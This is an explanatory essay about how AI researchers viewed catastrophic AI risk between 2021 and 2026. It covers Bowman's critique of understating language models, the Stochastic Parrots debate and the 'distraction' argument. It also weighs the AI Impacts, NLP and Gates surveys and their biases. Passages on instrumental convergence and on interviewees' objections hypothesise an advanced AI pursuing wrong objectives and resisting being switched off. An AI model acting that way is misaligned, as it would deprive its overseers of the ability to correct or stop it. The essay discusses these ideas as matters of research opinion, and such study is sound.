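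Some researchers cited old failures as evidence about current models. A 2017 study had shown that adding irrelevant sentences to a text could easily make systems answer questions about it wrongly. Researchers were still citing the study, although error rates on its tests had halved by 2019. Bowman also looked at ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. On one small test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%.

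Bowman also criticised Stochastic Parrots directly for citing poor results on specially filtered tests as evidence that models did not understand language. Some researchers build such tests by keeping questions that existing models get wrong. If a student answered 95 of 100 questions correctly and a teacher made a new exam from the other five, the student would score zero, and that score would reveal little about what they know. The tests cited in the paper used weaker models to choose the questions, which makes the distortion less extreme, but Bowman thought their scores were still a poor measure of ability.

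He accepted an earlier argument by Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, provided that "meaning" is defined as a relation between language and something outside it. But he pointed out that this implies nothing about how well the system will perform tasks that consist entirely of language. A program could translate perfectly and still have no access to meaning by this definition.

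Bowman gave two reasons why understatement was dangerous. A company that can see its hiring program working will not trust researchers who call the program useless, and may then ignore them when they say it discriminates. Understatement could also leave the field unprepared for much more capable systems. He introduced readers to instrumental convergence and the difficulty of specifying safe objectives. He also warned that AI could make its owners almost unaccountable, and that dangerous flaws in a neural network might be hard to see.

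Bowman called none of these arguments conclusive, but thought that even a small chance of global catastrophe would justify a dramatic response. He added that if the fears were unfounded, language researchers should explain why, because one foundation alone had already spent more than $200 million on the subject. His examples show that understatement happened, but not how common it was, and he did not test whether it made companies less willing to listen.

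### Catastrophic risk for a machine learning audience

Other researchers were also trying to make catastrophic risk a normal topic in machine learning. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, presented the subject as safety engineering, with examples from aviation and nuclear power. Boeing, for instance, took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with a competitor, and two crashes killed 346 people. Hendrycks and his colleagues thought AI companies might face similar pressure, and that designing safety in early would be cheaper than adding it later.

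They divided the work into four areas:

| Area | What researchers would try to do |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Build models that withstand attacks and very unusual events |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse, false confidence and hidden abilities |
| Alignment | Build models that safely pursue human values that are hard to specify |
| Systemic safety | Use machine learning to reduce wider dangers, such as cyberattacks |

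Many of the problems were already familiar. A self-driving car has to recognise a stop sign but ignore one printed on a shirt. When a forecasting model gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain 70% of the time. A researcher could work on either problem without taking a view on superintelligence, which probably made the agenda easier to accept.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, included a subsection on catastrophic risk. A foundation model is a single model that developers adapt for many purposes, and the report warns that one flaw could therefore cause failures in many places at once. Suppose a power station's control system and its backup each fail once in a thousand emergencies. Both would fail together once in a million emergencies if the failures were independent, but could do so once in a thousand if both systems relied on the same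 model and shared its flaw.

The report's other concern was that developers might give models goals that were easy to specify but wrong. This is close to Russell's argument about fixed objectives, but the Stanford report is about models that companies were already building.

These papers had more in common with Stochastic Parrots than the later dispute might suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues complained that language models gave fluent but entirely made-up explanations, and Bender and colleagues worried about people trusting fluent text. Both groups wanted developers to think about failures before building a system. They differed mainly on whether to prepare for abilities that models did not yet have.

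### Do distant risks displace present harms?

Gebru had long been sceptical of such preparations. After a 2016 conference where she counted six other black people among 8,500 attendees, she wrote on Facebook that she was not worried about "machines taking over the world" but about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance" among AI researchers.

In November 2022 Gebru published "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'" in Wired. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI a serious existential risk. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) cite the article for what they call the distraction argument, which holds that concern about unlikely future disasters takes money, talent and attention away from harms that people are already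 suffering, especially people from marginalised groups.

Roytburg and Miller collected data relevant to this argument, though they did not test it. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed. Safety research had not driven ethics research out of the conferences. However, the counts cannot show whether there would have been more ethics papers without safety research, and the safety category includes work that has little to do with existential risk.

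About 94% of the papers fell into neither category. If every purely safety paper had been about ethics instead, the share of purely ethics papers would have risen from about 3% to 6%. Either subject could have added far more papers at these conferences by drawing on the rest of the field than by drawing on the other.

The two groups mostly worked separately. Roytburg and Miller classified 83.1% of collaborations as within one group. They also describe the links between the groups as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the groups. But randomly relabelling the authors gave 52.9%, so this result is less striking than it sounds. About half of the authors with at least two papers had produced work that touched on both subjects.

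However, two groups can ignore each other without competing for the same money. A donor who gives to AI safety because of existential risk might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention rather than to research on biased hiring programs. Political attention may be scarcer, because a legislature can pass only so many laws, but counting conference papers cannot show whether one group takes that attention from the other. The distraction argument is plausible in particular cases, but this evidence does not show that it is true in general.

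### Parrots in 2026

In a lecture at a Toronto hospital after ChatGPT's release, Bender (2023) still maintained that language models only mimic language "without understanding".

"Stochastic parrot" is now a badly misleading description of what language models can do. By 2026, models had solved famous open problems in mathematics, with proofs that computers checked line by line. Nobody can prove a new theorem by haphazardly stitching together familiar phrases. Models were also completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

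Bender and colleagues could reply that they said models succeed only at tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", and that a formal proof is such a task. That may be right, but the limit is not very reassuring if such tasks include proving famous theorems and writing software. The argument from training data has also become less relevant, because developers now train models on images and reward them for correct answers, in addition to training them to predict text.

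Other parts of the paper still hold true. A model cannot take responsibility for what it writes, and people trust fluent text too easily. The LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* criticizes people for continuing to use the phrase "stochastic parrots" after some of the claims behind it have been refuted. It attributes this partly to a lack of agreement on what those claims were.

### What papers can show about opinion

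The 2021 papers show that catastrophic risk was respectable enough for researchers at Google, OpenAI, Berkeley, Stanford and New York University to write about under their own names, but not that it was a common concern. Bowman, who wanted more discussion of it, wrote that the language-processing literature rarely mentioned it. Stochastic Parrots was cited many times, but not always by people who agreed with it. Bowman, for example, cited it to disagree.

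Employers also affect what researchers publish. After Gebru left, Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, complained inside Google about changes company lawyers had made to another paper on language models. According to Simonite, Carlini said the changes played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's technology. A company's published papers may therefore make its researchers look less worried than they are.

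## Surveys and interviews: how many researchers thought catastrophe possible

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, three projects surveyed or interviewed researchers who might otherwise have said nothing about AI risk. In the largest, half of those who answered thought there was at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts is a research group in Berkeley that studies the future of AI. Between June and August 2022, it emailed about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. It received 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the results.

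The main question about risk concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to assume HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Its example of an extremely bad effect was human extinction.

| Effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
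|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 24% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 14% |

Opinions about the worst outcome varied widely. A quarter of respondents gave it no chance at all, while 48% gave it at least 10%.

The mean is much higher than the median because some respondents gave very high numbers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 3%, 5%, 12% and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean is 14%. If the most worried researcher said 90% instead of 50%, the mean would rise to 22% and the median would stay at 5%. In the real survey, 9% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

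The median of 5% is the probability of catastrophe that the middle respondent gave, not the share of researchers who expected one. Most respondents were fairly optimistic. On average, they gave the two good outcomes a 50% chance and the two bad ones 31%.

### Why losing control seemed likelier than extinction

Katja Grace, who led the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that "extremely bad" seemed ambiguous in retrospect. She therefore added two questions that mentioned extinction explicitly, and gave them to different people. One asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer among 149 people was 5%. The other asked how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median among 162 people was 10%.

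These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be chance, since the two groups were small and contained different people. It might also come from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging likelihood by how well something fits a mental picture, which can make a story with a definite cause seem more likely than a vague one.

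AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 and found the same gap between the medians, which makes chance a weaker explanation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,321 answers to the broad question and 661 to the narrow one. The medians were again 5% and 10%, and the means were 16.2% and 19.4%. The narrow question's wording probably did raise people's estimates, though by less than the medians suggest. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

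### Important, but not the best thing to work on

AI Impacts also showed respondents a summary of Russell's argument about machines with the wrong objective. Of those who answered, 58% said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 4% said the problem was not real. But only 27% thought working on the problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 40% thought it was less valuable.

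Someone can consistently hold both views. In the same survey, 57% said the problem was harder than others in AI, and a researcher may reasonably put off a hard problem until there is a good way to begin. LeCun had said something similar in 2019, when he called the discussion premature. AI Impacts did not ask for reasons, so it is unclear how many respondents thought this way and how many were more interested in something else.

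Support for safety research had grown. In 2022, 69% of respondents thought society should give it more or much more priority, compared with 49% in 2016, and the share choosing "much more" rose from 14% to 33%. But AI Impacts defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than increasing its abilities. Its examples included research on existential risk, but also methods for making algorithms easier to interpret and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI. A respondent could therefore choose "much more" without believing that AI might ever threaten humanity.

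### What language researchers thought

In May and June 2022, researchers at New York University and elsewhere ran a separate survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP). One of the researchers, Samuel Bowman, had warned the year before against understating what language models can do. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports that 480 people completed the survey. Its results are based on the 327 who had co-written at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that criterion.

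Survey respondents could agree or disagree that it was plausible that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could lead this century to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed, at least weakly.

Some respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues concluded that the 36% figure underestimated how many people were seriously concerned about harm from AI. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions, because people choose the training data, design and uses of every system. The wording also seems to leave out misuse, since terrorists who used a model to help design a virus would themselves decide to release it.

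"Plausible" is also a weak word. One person might call a 1% chance plausible and another might require 20%, so the 36% cannot be compared directly with the AI Impacts figures. The 36% also excludes people who called the statement ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to answer. They made up less than a fifth of the group, so at least 29% of all respondents agreed.

Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely to agree. Michael and colleagues suggested that these groups might be more pessimistic about dangerous technology because existing technology had so often harmed them. This explanation is a guess, and each group contained only about 80 people. Still, the results fit poorly with the idea that the people concerned about catastrophe are mainly those unaffected by present harms.

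Among respondents, 58% said understanding the possible development, benefits and risks of artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% thought recent large models were significant steps towards it. They split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language, with 51% saying it could.

Scaling was much less popular than respondents expected. Only 17% agreed that existing techniques, given all the data and computation that might become available this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP. Respondents had predicted 47%, their largest error in the survey. Someone judging by researchers' Twitter posts in 2022 could easily have greatly overestimated the field's faith in scaling.

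The sample had the same weakness, since 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. It also overrepresented the United States, which accounted for 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, and underrepresented China, which accounted for 3% of respondents but 9% of members.

### The Gates interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field and the arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous. Ninety-two came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five came through recommendations. The project's page, *Interviews*, summarises what they said.

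Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Opinions were split. Those who disagreed often said that:

- researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI
- companies would test their systems and add safeguards before releasing them
- designers would choose objectives that did not cause the problem
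- alignment did not have to be perfect, and humans are not perfectly aligned with each other either

The interviewed researchers were also split on instrumental convergence. The most common objections were that designers would not give a system an objective that made it resist being switched off, and that humans or other AI systems would be watching it. LeCun and Pinker had already made most of these points in public. The interviews suggest that ordinary researchers also found them natural, whether or not they had followed those debates.

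Many of the interviewees thought advanced AI was a long way off. At some point in the conversation, 75% said it would arrive eventually. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years and 40% expected it to take between 50 and 200. Another 22% of interviewees thought it would never arrive, most often because they could not see how current progress would lead there. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse than about misaligned AI.

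Most interviewees had heard of AI safety (76%), but fewer had heard of AI alignment (41%). Gates asked 55 of them about working on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific question or an incentive. Those who declined often said it was not their problem, or that they wanted to see examples in existing systems.

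Five or six months later, 51% of the interviewees said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. They were reporting to the project that had interviewed them, and a lasting effect need not mean greater concern. Gates was also not a neutral pollster. According to its announcement, the *AI Risk Discussions* website, which holds 83 of the transcripts, is for a technical audience and offers counterarguments to the interviewees' objections. Still, one conversation probably would not have affected so many people if most of them had already thought the question through.

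### The people who did not answer

Nonresponse bias arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not, and it could greatly affect the 2022 AI Impacts result. Grace and colleagues report that 559 people answered the main question. The 48% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance were therefore about 268 people, or 6% of everyone AI Impacts contacted. The true share could be anything from 6%, if none of the others agreed with them, to 93%, if all of them did, though both extremes are very unlikely. If 30% of the others agreed, the true share would be about 32%, and it would be wrong to say that "nearly half of AI researchers" held this view.

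In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace argues that the bias is small. AI Impacts wrote to people individually, usually offered them money ($50 in the final round of 2022) and did not mention risk in the invitation. In 2022 it also tried putting different logos on the invitations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern about AI risk. Response rates were similar, though Grace concedes that this was not a careful experiment.

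The best evidence on whether views about AI risk affected who took part comes from the 2023 survey. Some respondents had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so fear of such machines is unlikely to have led them to take part. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power was 5%, the same as for all respondents. About 95% of the people who answered any question also reached the end, so few could have left because they objected to the questions about extinction.

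These checks make it unlikely that worried researchers produced the 5% median by rushing to answer. They are weaker evidence about researchers who never started because they disliked the exercise. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of them took the point of view of people who already believed in existential risk. Grace thinks such refusals are rare. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, for whatever reason.

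Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she does not usually reply to strangers who email asking her to do more work. She suspected that busy, senior people were less likely to answer. An earlier survey, from 2019, offers some support for this. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found that its respondents had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and is cited, than those who did not answer, and were more likely to work at universities than in companies. They did not consider the bias serious. Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, where researchers might have put other dangers first.

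### How the wording affects the answers

Dietterich's other complaint was that AI Impacts told people to assume HLMI would exist. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will ever build HLMI, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, would answer 10% to the main question, although their overall estimate of disaster from HLMI is 5%. But the two extinction questions did not include this assumption, and their medians were no lower.

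Small changes in wording had large effects on forecasts. In 2022 AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when this would be true of every occupation. Grace and colleagues calculated that respondents gave a 50% chance of the first by 2060 and of the second by 2164. The dates should be close, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

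Estimates of extinction risk may be just as fragile. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Karger's team in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. When the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the estimates were almost a million times lower. Grace replies that a person who means 0.0001% would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%, and that nobody else has found such a large effect. Her first point is probably right, but the experiment is still a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement.

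Few researchers mention extinction when they describe their worries in their own words. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. About 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to predict the future as if they had special knowledge of it, which they think conceals how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

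Their own survey had a lower response rate, with the analysed answers coming from about 4% of the people invited. Its result is also compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a person can think there is a 5% chance of human extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Their survey asked for people's greatest worry, so we can't tell from it how many considered a lesser worry serious. AI Impacts asked about extinction directly, which leaves open what people would have brought up themselves.

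### Who paid for the surveys

Some critics also distrust AI Impacts because of its funding. According to Scientific American, its backers include Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both connected with effective altruism. The FTX Future Fund, another such donor, encouraged the 2022 survey but went bankrupt before paying for it.

Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias. She has also written an essay on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. Nobody has produced evidence that funders altered the results, and AI Impacts published its questions and anonymised data. Sponsorship more plausibly affects which questions researchers choose to ask. A group with other interests might have asked about discrimination in the same detail, and newspapers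 would then have run different headlines.

### Earlier and later surveys

The 2022 median was not unusual:

| Year of survey | Responses | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2019 | 524 | 2% | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |

The 2019 figure may be lower because Zhang and colleagues told most of their respondents that HLMI meant machines able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. People may reasonably expect less harm from such machines than from ones that are better at everything, so the lower figure probably does not mean that researchers briefly stopped worrying. AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own.

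ChatGPT had a clear effect on forecasts but not on estimates of risk. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of HLMI moved about 13 years earlier. The mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put that chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the two explicit extinction questions hardly changed. AI Impacts had extended the 2023 survey from two publication venues to six, but NeurIPS and ICML authors gave answers very similar to the rest. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its FAQ lists those results as "coming soon".

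Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at how much researchers knew about the arguments. Of 111 people with machine learning experience, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the people least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to look for them. Professional safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and they would produce the same pattern by themselves if the group were large enough.

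Field's results also show why agreement with mild statements should be interpreted cautiously. In the same group, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

### The forecasts and what happened

By December 2026, AI had not reached HLMI, which would have to do physical jobs such as wiring a house as well as intellectual ones. The 2022 forecast of 2059 could therefore still prove right, or even too early. But researchers badly underestimated progress in mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals, and about 27 to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carried a $1 million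 reward. AI solved one within three years. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

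Even in 2025, experts disagreed widely about how quickly AI would advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey from that year in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

An error about timing does not show that the estimates of risk were too low, because the main AI Impacts question was about what would happen if HLMI arrived, not when. The error does more to weaken a reason many researchers gave for not working on AI risk, which was that advanced AI was too far away to study usefully. That view was respectable in 2022, but it depended on forecasts that researchers had little ability to make.
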